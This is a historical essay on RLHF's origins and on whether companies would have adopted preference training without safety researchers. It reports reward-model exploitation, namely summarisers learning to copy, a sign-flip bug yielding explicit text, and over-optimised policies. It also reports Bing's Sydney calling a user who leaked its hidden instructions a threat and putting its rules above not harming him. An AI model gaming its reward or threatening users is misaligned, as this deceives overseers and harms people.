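Ziegler and colleagues found that the model had mostly learned to summarize by copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It was somewhat selective, and usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Copying also helped keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. For the model fine-tuned on examples, which paraphrased badly and mixed up names, only 8 and 19 were.

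Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, so copying was a safe way to score well. That doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The team suspected that some labellers were judging accuracy quickly by checking whether the sentences appeared in the source. Two of the researchers picked the same best summary about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. Because the team collected judgements continuously during training, the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's answers by the time the team noticed the problem.

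In a stranger failure, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward while the cheerful-text model was training overnight. The sign of the drift penalty flipped too, so the penalty still kept the model's language natural. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

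A company deciding whether to invest in the method in late 2019 would have had mixed evidence. The method changed a model's style cheaply and effectively, but after 60,000 judgements the summariser still did worse than copying the first three sentences of the text. A product team might have given up at that point. Irving's team saw summarisation as practice for amplification and debate, so it had a reason to continue even if the summaries were poor.

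### Better summaries, and the handover to production

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked on improving the quality of the judgements. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which gave them time to check the answers. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

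The team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. After the smaller model was trained on feedback, people preferred its summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate the human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better still, and 45% of its summaries received the highest possible rating, compared with 20% for an imitation model of the same size.

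The models trained on feedback did better partly because they wrote longer summaries, which covered more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between the two larger models. After they corrected for length, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The same model summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained specifically on news, although its own fine-tuning included no news summaries.

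When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies harder and harder against an early version of the reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until people tended to dislike the ones it scored highest. But doubling the reward model's parameters raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1 points. Companies were making their language models larger for other reasons, so anyone who tried the method later would have found it easier to get good results than Irving's team had with GPT-2.

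The comparison with imitation wasn't entirely fair. The imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of paid, supervised work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't been able to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries for the imitation models. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from learning from comparisons and how much came from paying for careful human judgement. A company could have spent the same money on better examples. The method also required a lot of computation, with about 320 GPU-days needed to train the larger model by reinforcement learning.

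Christiano thought the result was polished enough for production. Some members of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and their work eventually moved to a separate team, led by Ryan Lowe, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI by then, took over what remained of his team. Without the safety project, OpenAI would have lacked both the published method and the people who knew how to make it work.

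### Their motives, and whether anyone else could have done it

The researchers gave safety reasons for their work well before anyone knew that the method would help to sell chatbots. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), which announced the first results on OpenAI's website, begins with the danger of giving a powerful system a slightly wrong goal and presents the work as a step towards safe AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano guessed that failing to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation. He called the number made up, but thought that good research might halve the loss. One extra researcher, he thought, might contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the value of the future. Someone who reasons like this would work on the problem even if it had no commercial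 value.

The papers also gave reasons that would appeal to anyone building language models. Ziegler and colleagues called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, they argued that training a model to imitate text can't correct the mistakes it makes when writing on its own, and that automatic measures of quality are poor substitutes for human judgement. They singled out dialogue, where the goal is hard to define without asking the person taking part. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that long-term concerns about misaligned AI had motivated their methods "in part", and suggested also using the methods for translation, speech and music.

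So a company would have had good reasons of its own to develop the method once it had capable language models, and the records of this project can't show how long it would have taken to act on them. The video game experiments may not even have been necessary. Ziegler and colleagues took the practice of asking people to choose between outputs from the 2017 paper for their language work, but older work could also have supplied it. The 2017 work added evidence that the approach was affordable and a team that had already made it work once. Ziegler and colleagues also cited a concurrent paper in which Florian Böhm and others learned a reward from human ratings of news summaries and trained a summariser on it with reinforcement learning.

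## Similar work by researchers outside the safety community, 2016 to 2020

In 2018 a team working with eBay came close to using RLHF on a commercial language system. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues fitted a model to shoppers' ratings of translations and trained the translation system partly on its predictions. They didn't cite the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind paper, and the translations got no better. Within eighteen months, university groups had made similar methods work for translation and summarisation. The summarisation work came out in the same month as OpenAI's first paper on training language models from human preferences. How much we can infer from this about a world without safety research depends on where these groups got their ideas and how far their systems were from something a company could sell.

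### Translation

Translation was a natural place to start because websites already asked users to rate machine translations from one to five stars. From 2015, Artem Sokolov, Stefan Riezler and others studied how a system could learn from a single score for each translation it produced, without seeing a correct translation. They tested this with simulated scores.

In July 2017, a month after Christiano and colleagues published their paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber published *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, which called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". Their scores came from BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches one written by a person. They distorted these scores to resemble human ratings by rounding them, adding noise or making the simulated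 rater harsh or generous. After one pass through about 167,000 German sentences, the average score rose by 2.8 points from 38.3. Noise as large as in real human ratings reduced the gain by about 30%. The system learned to predict its scores, which made training steadier, but it had no reward model that could replace the rater, so it still needed a new score for every translation.

The eBay team had real ratings, about 148,000 of them, covering 69,412 product titles translated from English to Spanish. The ratings were nearly useless. Half the titles had an average of five stars, and when three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the shoppers'. Shoppers may have been rating the product, the photograph or the whole purchase rather than the translation. A system trained directly on the ratings did no better than one trained on randomly shuffled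 ratings. When the team added a learned reward model, the system's translations scored higher on that model, but their BLEU scores barely changed and a second automatic measure got worse. The reward model had overrated translations with serious mistakes.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler responded by collecting better judgements. Sixteen university students who knew German and English rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the comparisons, adding automatically scored translations so that the models wouldn't overfit such small samples. They then trained the translation system by reinforcement learning against each model. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1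 with the model based on ratings, and to 27.8 with the one based on comparisons. Training directly on the ratings, with no reward model, gave 27.5.

This experiment applied every part of RLHF to language sixteen months before OpenAI published its own version. The gain was small. The researchers estimated that training on correct translations from the same source could have added up to seven points. But they had measured an improvement with about thirty students, and they expected larger studies to do better.

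### Summarisation

*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), from the Technical University of Darmstadt, describes a summariser designed to adapt to its user. The user compares pairs of summaries of the same set of news articles and picks the better one in each pair. From these choices, the system learns a Bradley–Terry ranking of possible summaries, then uses reinforcement learning to find one that ranks highly. Earlier methods for learning from this kind of feedback needed hundreds of thousands of choices. With 10 choices, this system did as well as a competing method did with 100. It could only select sentences from the articles. It ran on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory.

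A program gave the answers by comparing each summary with ones that people had written. People took part only at the end, when seven of them compared summaries of three topics and all preferred those produced by the new method. The following year, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) reported experiments in which real users gave the preferences, and found that they could do so easily and reliably.

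Gao, Meyer and Gurevych also wrote the study closest to OpenAI's, with three colleagues. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) started from a problem with ROUGE, the automatic measure that most researchers used as a reward. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. In a set of 2,500 summaries that people had rated, more than half of those with good ROUGE scores had not received good ratings.

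Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings that other researchers had collected to evaluate summarisers. The ratings covered 500 news articles with five summaries each, which gives ten pairs of summaries per article and 5,000 in all. Five crowd workers had scored each summary. The reward model used BERT, a language model from Google, to process the article and the summary, and a small added network turned the result into a score. Training it on pairs, with the same formula that OpenAI used, worked slightly better than training it on the ratings directly. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.3 for ROUGE.

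They used the reward model to train two summarisers. The first picked out sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles, giving them an average of 2.52 on a three-point scale, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two strong competitors. The second also picked out sentences, but passed them to a separate program for rewording. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles and preferred the version trained on the learned reward for 75% of the articles, against 15% for the version trained on ROUGE.

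### Dialogue and robots

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, built a chatbot that learned from how people reacted to it. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a public website and recorded 14,232 exchanges. They wrote formulas that rewarded a bot when it asked questions and when users sounded happier, typed more, kept talking or laughed. They measured laughter by counting each "ha". No part of the reward was learned from human judgements of quality.

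The bot needed a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without it, the bot asked a question in every turn and made each reply as long as possible, whether or not it made sense. With the penalty, it became polite and cheerful. Paid testers rated bots trained this way above those trained by other reinforcement learning methods. The bots also drew better reactions from users than the original model did, but their quality ratings were no higher. OpenAI borrowed this penalty for its language work, so safety researchers got an important component of their method from outside the safety community.

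In robotics, Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia presented *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* at a 2017 conference. They learned how people wanted a simulated car to drive by repeatedly asking them which of two trajectories they preferred. The reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers chose, and a planner used it to control the car. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), which Sadigh co-wrote, gives ordinary engineering reasons for this research: rewards are hard to design, and people struggle to demonstrate movements on a robot with many joints. But Dragan was one of the first investigators at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety centre that opened at Berkeley in 2016, so this group wasn't clearly outside the safety community.

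The other groups were outside the safety community. Their papers give no sign of concern about advanced AI, and their funding came from ordinary sources. The German Research Foundation supported the Heidelberg and Darmstadt work. Nguyen and colleagues had US National Science Foundation grants and an Amazon research award, and MIT programmes supported Jaques and colleagues.

### Who had read the 2017 paper

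Parallel work is better evidence if its authors didn't rely on the 2017 paper. The last column of the table shows whether each paper cites it.

| Study | Task | Human feedback | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Result | Use of the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Translation | None; simulated ratings | No | Yes | Better automatic scores | Not cited; cites older work on human feedback |
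| Sadigh and colleagues | Simulated driving | Comparisons | Yes, linear | No, a planner | Learned faster by choosing its questions | Appeared at about the same time |
| Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues | Translation at eBay | 148,000 star ratings | Yes | Yes, mostly from stored data | No improvement | Not cited; builds on earlier translation research |
| Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler | Translation | Ratings of 800 translations, 400 comparisons | Yes | Yes | Up to 1.1 BLEU points better | Source of the formula for comparisons |
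| Gao and colleagues (2018) | Summarisation | 10 or 100 simulated comparisons | Yes, a linear ranking | Yes | Seven people preferred its summaries | Cited only as an example |
| Böhm and colleagues | Summarisation | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | Yes | Yes | Higher human ratings | Not cited |
| Jaques and colleagues | Dialogue | Reactions in 14,232 exchanges | No, formulas | Yes | Better than other RL methods | Cited as an approach that doesn't scale |

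Only one of the seven borrowed part of its method from the 2017 paper, and its best result would probably have appeared at about the same time without that paper. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler credit Christiano and colleagues for the method they used to learn from comparisons, but they got better results from ratings. A reward model for ratings needs only ordinary regression, and Riezler and Kreutzer had already used one at eBay.

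However, a missing citation doesn't establish that researchers worked independently. Böhm and colleagues don't mention the 2017 paper, but three of them had cited it in Gao and colleagues' 2018 paper. They also cite the Heidelberg study, which borrowed its formula from the 2017 paper. They may still have taken nothing from the 2017 paper, since the formula was standard and Gao's group had close links to the older academic field. Gao and colleagues thank Fürnkranz and Wirth in their paper. Yet they called their method APRIL without citing the 2012 robot-learning method of the same name, even though they cite the survey that describes it.

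By late 2018, almost everyone in these fields had heard of the OpenAI and DeepMind work. Even *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a follow-up to the driving study, cites it. The earliest papers are therefore the clearest evidence of independent work, but they are also the furthest from a working version of RLHF for language.

### How close Böhm and colleagues came to OpenAI's system

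Both groups turned a pretrained language model into a reward model for summaries, trained a summariser against it by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with human judges. Böhm and colleagues also suggested using the approach for translation and dialogue.

The largest difference was that OpenAI trained a language model that wrote its summaries word by word, so the same procedure could later train it to answer questions or follow instructions. The Darmstadt researchers used reinforcement learning only to teach their systems which sentences to select. The program that reworded those sentences had learned by imitation, and the reward did not correct its mistakes. In one summary, a boxer's promise to be on time for a workout became a promise by his opponent about the fight.

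Selecting sentences also made the problem easier. A system that can only choose sentences from an article has few ways to exploit a flawed reward model, and it needs no drift penalty because it can't drift into nonsense. The researchers helped it further by adding a small reward for choosing any of the first three sentences, which usually make a decent summary of a news story. OpenAI's first summariser had no such bonus and still learned mostly to copy, so in September 2019 the two groups' summaries differed less than their methods did.

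The gap widened over the following year, mostly because OpenAI spent more. Böhm and colleagues used ratings that somebody else had paid for, all of other systems' summaries. They didn't collect judgements of their own system's output to improve the reward model. They left BERT's roughly 340 million parameters unchanged, partly because they had so little data and partly because adjusting them took too much computing. By September 2020 OpenAI's largest summariser was about twenty times the size of BERT, and OpenAI had collected about thirteen times as many comparisons as Böhm and colleagues could form from their ratings.

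A large technology company could have supplied all of this, but it would also have needed a language model good enough to be worth training and a reason to believe that more judgements would improve the results. Böhm and colleagues presented their small data set as an advantage, pointing out that competing systems learned from 287,000 articles with summaries. Gao's group had likewise tried to use only ten answers. Both groups treated human feedback as scarce, as the robotics researchers had before them, so they couldn't show what tens of thousands of careful comparisons would do.

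### Would one of these groups have got there?

The parallel work makes it very unlikely that applying the idea to language depended on safety researchers. Translation researchers went from simulated scores to a reward model trained on real people's judgements in less than a year. Summarisation researchers had a reason unrelated to safety to want a learned reward, since their automatic measures were poor. Without the 2017 paper and everything that followed from it, researchers would probably still have published examples of language systems trained using learned models of human judgements by 2019 or 2020.

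There is less reason to think that one of these groups would soon have applied the method to a large general-purpose language model, since none of them had one. Their field also remained small. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) says that few researchers had studied how best to learn from real human feedback. It also says that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the comparisons in OpenAI's work, which is unfair, since both of OpenAI's summarisation papers report how often labellers agreed. Hindsight also makes these studies look closer to RLHF than they may have seemed at the time. Anyone who knows how the method turned out can search thousands of papers for the most similar ones, while projects that might have led to other methods get no attention.

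The two projects with the most direct access to users also moved away from asking them for judgements. After the star ratings failed, the eBay team tried a reward based on searches. If a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the system earned a reward for using the shopper's search words. This raised the share of search words that appeared in the translated titles from 46% to 68%. BLEU also rose by six points, though most of that gain came from imitating eBay's existing translations. The team planned to keep updating the system with data on what users did.

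Jaques and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They let users vote individual replies up or down, but few did, and a bot trained on the votes got lower ratings than one trained to make users sound happy. The margins of error overlapped, and the comparison is weak evidence of what paid labellers could have achieved. Still, a company reading these two papers in 2019 would have had good reason to train its chatbot on clicks, mood and time spent talking, all of which it could collect for free. Christiano and his colleagues wanted people's considered judgements because their plans for safe AI depended on those judgements. Without that reason, companies might well have tried the free signals first and paid for comparisons only if the results were disappointing.

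## Experiments comparing human-preference training with its substitutes

Without RLHF, a company would still have had to turn a text predictor into something customers could use, and it had other ways to do that. If one of them worked nearly as well, losing RLHF would have changed the products very little. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that companies have since replaced several times, but companies were also choosing their methods in those years.

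### Prompts, demonstrations and public data

Ouyang and colleagues ran the most complete test for the InstructGPT project. They started each version of the model from the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, tested every version on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and asked labellers which answers were better.

The alternative that took the least work was a better prompt. Two of the researchers competed, each spending an hour looking for the opening text that made GPT-3 follow instructions best, and the team used the reward model to pick the winner. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers written by labellers took more work. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which consist of standard language tasks phrased as instructions.

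| Version of GPT-3 compared with InstructGPT | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| No further training | 85% |
| No further training, with the winning prompt | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on labellers' example answers | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on example answers matters most here, because that is what a company would most likely have done instead. InstructGPT beat the supervised model about 73% of the time, which in chess would correspond to a lead of about 175 Elo points. That is a clear advantage, but the supervised model still did better in about a quarter of comparisons. These percentages are rough, because InstructGPT beat the supervised model and GPT-3 with a good prompt about equally often, even though the supervised model did better than the prompted GPT-3 in the overall results.

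The public collections did worse because their tasks differed from what customers wanted. Classification and question answering, which researchers can score automatically, made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A company that relied on academic data would have built a worse product than one that paid for its own examples.

InstructGPT also used more human work than the supervised model, since it was trained on the rankings as well as the example answers. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the effect of spending the same money on more examples instead. Stiennon's comparison with imitation had the same weakness. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did, which suggests that the first group wasn't just favouring a model that had learned from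 their own choices.

The computation RLHF required would not have deterred a company. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation), while RLHF took 60 and supervised fine-tuning took 4.9. But OpenAI already had a usable product without RLHF. Most of the prompts in the study came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained only on example answers.

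### A thousand good examples

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows, a small number of well-chosen examples might be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at Meta in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to guides, wrote 200 themselves and chose 50 from an academic collection.

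Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other companies' models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than the answer from text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, whose answer they preferred the other 57% of the time.

The result showed that a company could get a respectable assistant from very little data. It's weaker evidence about RLHF, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different pretrained models. Either the fine-tuning or the pretrained model could explain a difference in their performance. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues would have had to train LLaMA with RLHF too.

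LIMA also used some human preferences. For questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the researchers used the top-voted answer and required a score of at least 10. A smaller model trained on unfiltered answers was rated half a point less helpful on average, on a six-point scale, than the same model trained on filtered ones. Votes like these were free to collect, so a company that had never heard of RLHF could have done the same.

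Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on tests of conversation. But he thinks casual readers drew the wrong lesson from *LIMA*, because those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He says this is why Meta wouldn't have trained its own Llama chat models on the LIMA examples alone.

### Keeping the comparisons without the reinforcement learning

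Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the human comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, so it tests a different part of RLHF. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it from RLHF's goal of earning a high reward while staying close to the starting model.

That problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the drift penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling factor is too expensive to compute because it involves every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

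r = β × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The formula for predicting a person's choice uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the last term is the same for both and cancels. The difference then depends only on probabilities that the two language models can compute directly.

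Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made answer A four times as likely as it was under the reference model and answer B half as likely. Leaving out the shared term, A's reward is 0.5 × ln 4, or about 0.69, and B's is 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about −0.35. The difference is 1.04, so the model predicts that about 74% of people would choose A. If the labeller chose A, training raises A's probability further and lowers B's. The changes are larger when the model gives the higher reward to the answer the labeller rejected.

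Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 6-billion-parameter model and the comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from ordinary RLHF. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Fine-tuning the supervised model to imitate only the preferred summaries barely improved it.

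The same tests give another estimate of how much RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning. People preferred the supervised model's summaries to the RLHF model's 43% of the time, so RLHF's lead was much smaller than in the InstructGPT study. With only 122 responses, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and the true difference could be close to zero. The RLHF model also came from public software, and such software didn't always work well. In a separate dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't find settings at which a publicly available RLHF model did better than the model without fine-tuning.

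For dialogue, the researchers therefore compared DPO with another substitute, which stood in for RLHF. The model wrote 128 answers to each question, and they kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better with only one answer. The 128-answer method requires no reinforcement learning, so a company could have used it early on, but few could have afforded it for every customer.

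These results suggest that reinforcement learning was the easier part of RLHF to replace, and that much of the benefit came from the comparisons. They don't show that companies would have had DPO without RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues started from RLHF's objective, including its drift penalty, and tested DPO on data that other teams had collected for RLHF. Someone with a set of comparisons could have tried the obvious approach of making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, but Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple version of this could make the model degenerate.

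### Later evidence, and feedback from AI systems

DPO also took time to catch on. Lambert writes that it produced no clearly influential models until the autumn of 2023, when several teams, including ones he worked with, found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each training step). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages over RLHF.

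In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert recalls that many companies doubted they needed RLHF after ChatGPT's release, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. He thinks later evidence clearly contradicts this. Researchers kept proposing ways to approximate RLHF with a little supervised fine-tuning, he writes, but studies have repeatedly found that developers who want the best performance can't easily do without preference training. He also says that RLHF generalises far better across subjects than supervised fine-tuning, and that since late 2023 developers have needed some form of preference training to release a competitive model.

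Lambert has built many of these models, so he knows the field well but also has a stake in the method. He notes that the doubts lasted longest among open research groups, which couldn't afford to spend between $100,000 and $1 million on data. The companies that adopted RLHF early did better, but they probably also had more money for everything else. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, provides a cleaner comparison. It raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing almost nothing except the post-training. The new post-training recipe changed several things at once, so the gain doesn't measure how much preference training contributed.

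A company can also train with AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human judges and compares the answers, usually according to written criteria. A year after open developers began using UltraFeedback, a data set of GPT-4's judgements, Lambert considered it arguably still the best preference data for them. In the LIMA study, Claude, which Anthropic had trained with AI feedback, did nearly as well against LIMA as GPT-4 did, although Claude and GPT-4 had different pretrained models.

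People no longer have to make every comparison, but it is less clear that companies could have started with AI judges. Rafailov and colleagues describe AI feedback as using models already trained on human feedback to follow instructions. A good supervised model might also have been able to judge answers, but early models would probably have been unreliable.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

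OpenAI's products offered a less controlled comparison. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003 as the successor to text-davinci-002. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI had trained the older model by supervised fine-tuning and the newer one by RLHF. Scale had helped OpenAI hire its labellers, so Scale had a commercial interest in showing that their work was useful.

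Christiano thought the improvement between the two models was real but modest, as the direct comparisons he had seen suggested. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy for anyone to try. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

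Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risk, disagreed. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and argued that collecting good enough examples for supervised fine-tuning would have been much harder. He also thought supervised fine-tuning would have given OpenAI less control over details, including whether the chatbot said controversial things. He considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

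Some experienced users blamed RLHF for the narrow, repetitive answers of text-davinci-002, and had to correct themselves when OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning. This supports Christiano's view that the two methods could produce similar behaviour. But text-davinci-002 had also benefited from human judgement, because OpenAI fine-tuned it partly on the model's own answers that labellers had given the highest rating. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 therefore shows roughly what a reward model and reinforcement learning added to selecting good answers by hand. OpenAI also warned that its models might differ in their training data, so differences between the two may have had other causes.

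### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, which called itself Sydney in some conversations. According to the encyclopaedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a user called Marvin von Hagen published the chatbot's hidden instructions on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it found his post through a web search, called him a potential threat and wrote, "my rules are more important than not harming you".

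Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post from the same month. He suggested that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned an early GPT-4 from OpenAI on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that this matched some of his own suspicions.

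Habryka took Sydney as evidence for his side. If Branwen was right, a large company had tried the next best alternative to RLHF and got a chatbot that Habryka called economically unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. Others thought Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot did not, even though they were trained without RLHF.

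In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Branwen later wrote that the absence of RLHF had been confirmed too, but the public evidence for that is less direct. He pointed out that Microsoft's most thorough description of the training mentioned nothing like RLHF. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. The warning suggests the model needed more work before release, but doesn't show that RLHF was what was missing.

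Even if Branwen was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of RLHF. It had a newer pretrained model and could search the web, which is how it found von Hagen's post. Its repetitiveness suggests that careful supervised training would have produced something better. Sydney is more useful as evidence of how a company might behave. Microsoft released the chatbot despite OpenAI's warning and limited the length of conversations when it misbehaved. A company without RLHF might have relied on restrictions like this for some time.

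### Typical answers and rare failures

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Christiano was comparing the quality of typical answers, whereas Habryka was mostly concerned with the worst ones. A test of which model people prefer is a poor measure of the worst answers. Suppose one model says something alarming once in every 1,000 conversations and another does so once in every 10,000. On a test of 300 prompts, the worse model has only about a 26% chance of failing even once. If each model had 10 million conversations a day, the worse one would produce 10,000 alarming answers daily and the better one 1,000.

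RLHF may do better at avoiding bad answers than at improving good ones, since comparisons also show a model what people reject. LIMA's training data included only 13 harmful or abusive requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. Ten prompts are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the researchers didn't train an RLHF version for comparison.

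The InstructGPT results fit this expectation less well. The supervised model was the least toxic of those Ouyang and colleagues tested for toxic language, but labellers also liked its answers least in that test, perhaps because the answers were very short or broken. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked for respectful answers, but much more toxic when asked for toxic ones. It also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the prompt (21% of the time against 41%). GPT-3 had no fine-tuning in that comparison, so the supervised stage may account for some of the improvement.

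InstructGPT produced toxic text when asked to because labellers were told to put helpfulness first during training. RLHF can also make a model refuse such requests if the company collects enough comparisons in which labellers prefer refusals.

### From a measured advantage to a counterfactual

All these tests measure how much better RLHF was than a substitute at one date, when researchers already knew about both. Without RLHF, companies would have put more effort into the substitutes. For instance, OpenAI could have had labellers pick out more of the model's best answers and trained the model to imitate them. The measured advantage of RLHF therefore probably overstates what customers would have lost after a few years of such work.

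But some of the substitutes would have been worse without RLHF. Alpaca, another supervised model in the LIMA study, learned from 52,000 examples that its developers had generated with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

A larger advantage also doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers made more difference. If RLHF was only slightly better, customers would have lost little without it, but if it was much better, companies would have had more reason to look for it, and the first to find it would have had a visibly better product for others to copy. Customers would have lost the most if the advantage was large but hard to notice in early trials. OpenAI's summarisation work was somewhat like this, with poor results in 2019 and much better ones a year later.

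## When and how AI companies adopted the method

If any company with a capable language model could see the advantages of RLHF, some company without ties to safety research should have developed it before ChatGPT made it famous. Habryka argued to Christiano that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, since OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

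### Who used RLHF before ChatGPT

The table gives the date of each system's first paper or public release.

| Date | Company and system | Training | Staff links to the early OpenAI and DeepMind safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Google, FLAN | Imitation of answers to standard language tasks | None apparent |
| December 2021 | OpenAI, WebGPT | RLHF, for answering questions with web searches | Two authors had worked on the summarisation project |
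| January 2022 | Google, LaMDA | Imitation, plus filtering and ranking by predicted ratings | None apparent |
| March 2022 | OpenAI, InstructGPT | RLHF | Christiano and Leike are authors |
| March 2022 | DeepMind, GopherCite | RLHF | Irving is an author |
| April 2022 | Anthropic, an unnamed assistant | RLHF | Amodei and Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper |
| August 2022 | Meta, BlenderBot 3 | Imitation on many dialogue tasks | None apparent |
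| September 2022 | DeepMind, Sparrow | RLHF, plus a model that predicts broken rules | Irving was one of three supervisors |
| November 2022 | OpenAI, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | RLHF | Used InstructGPT's methods |
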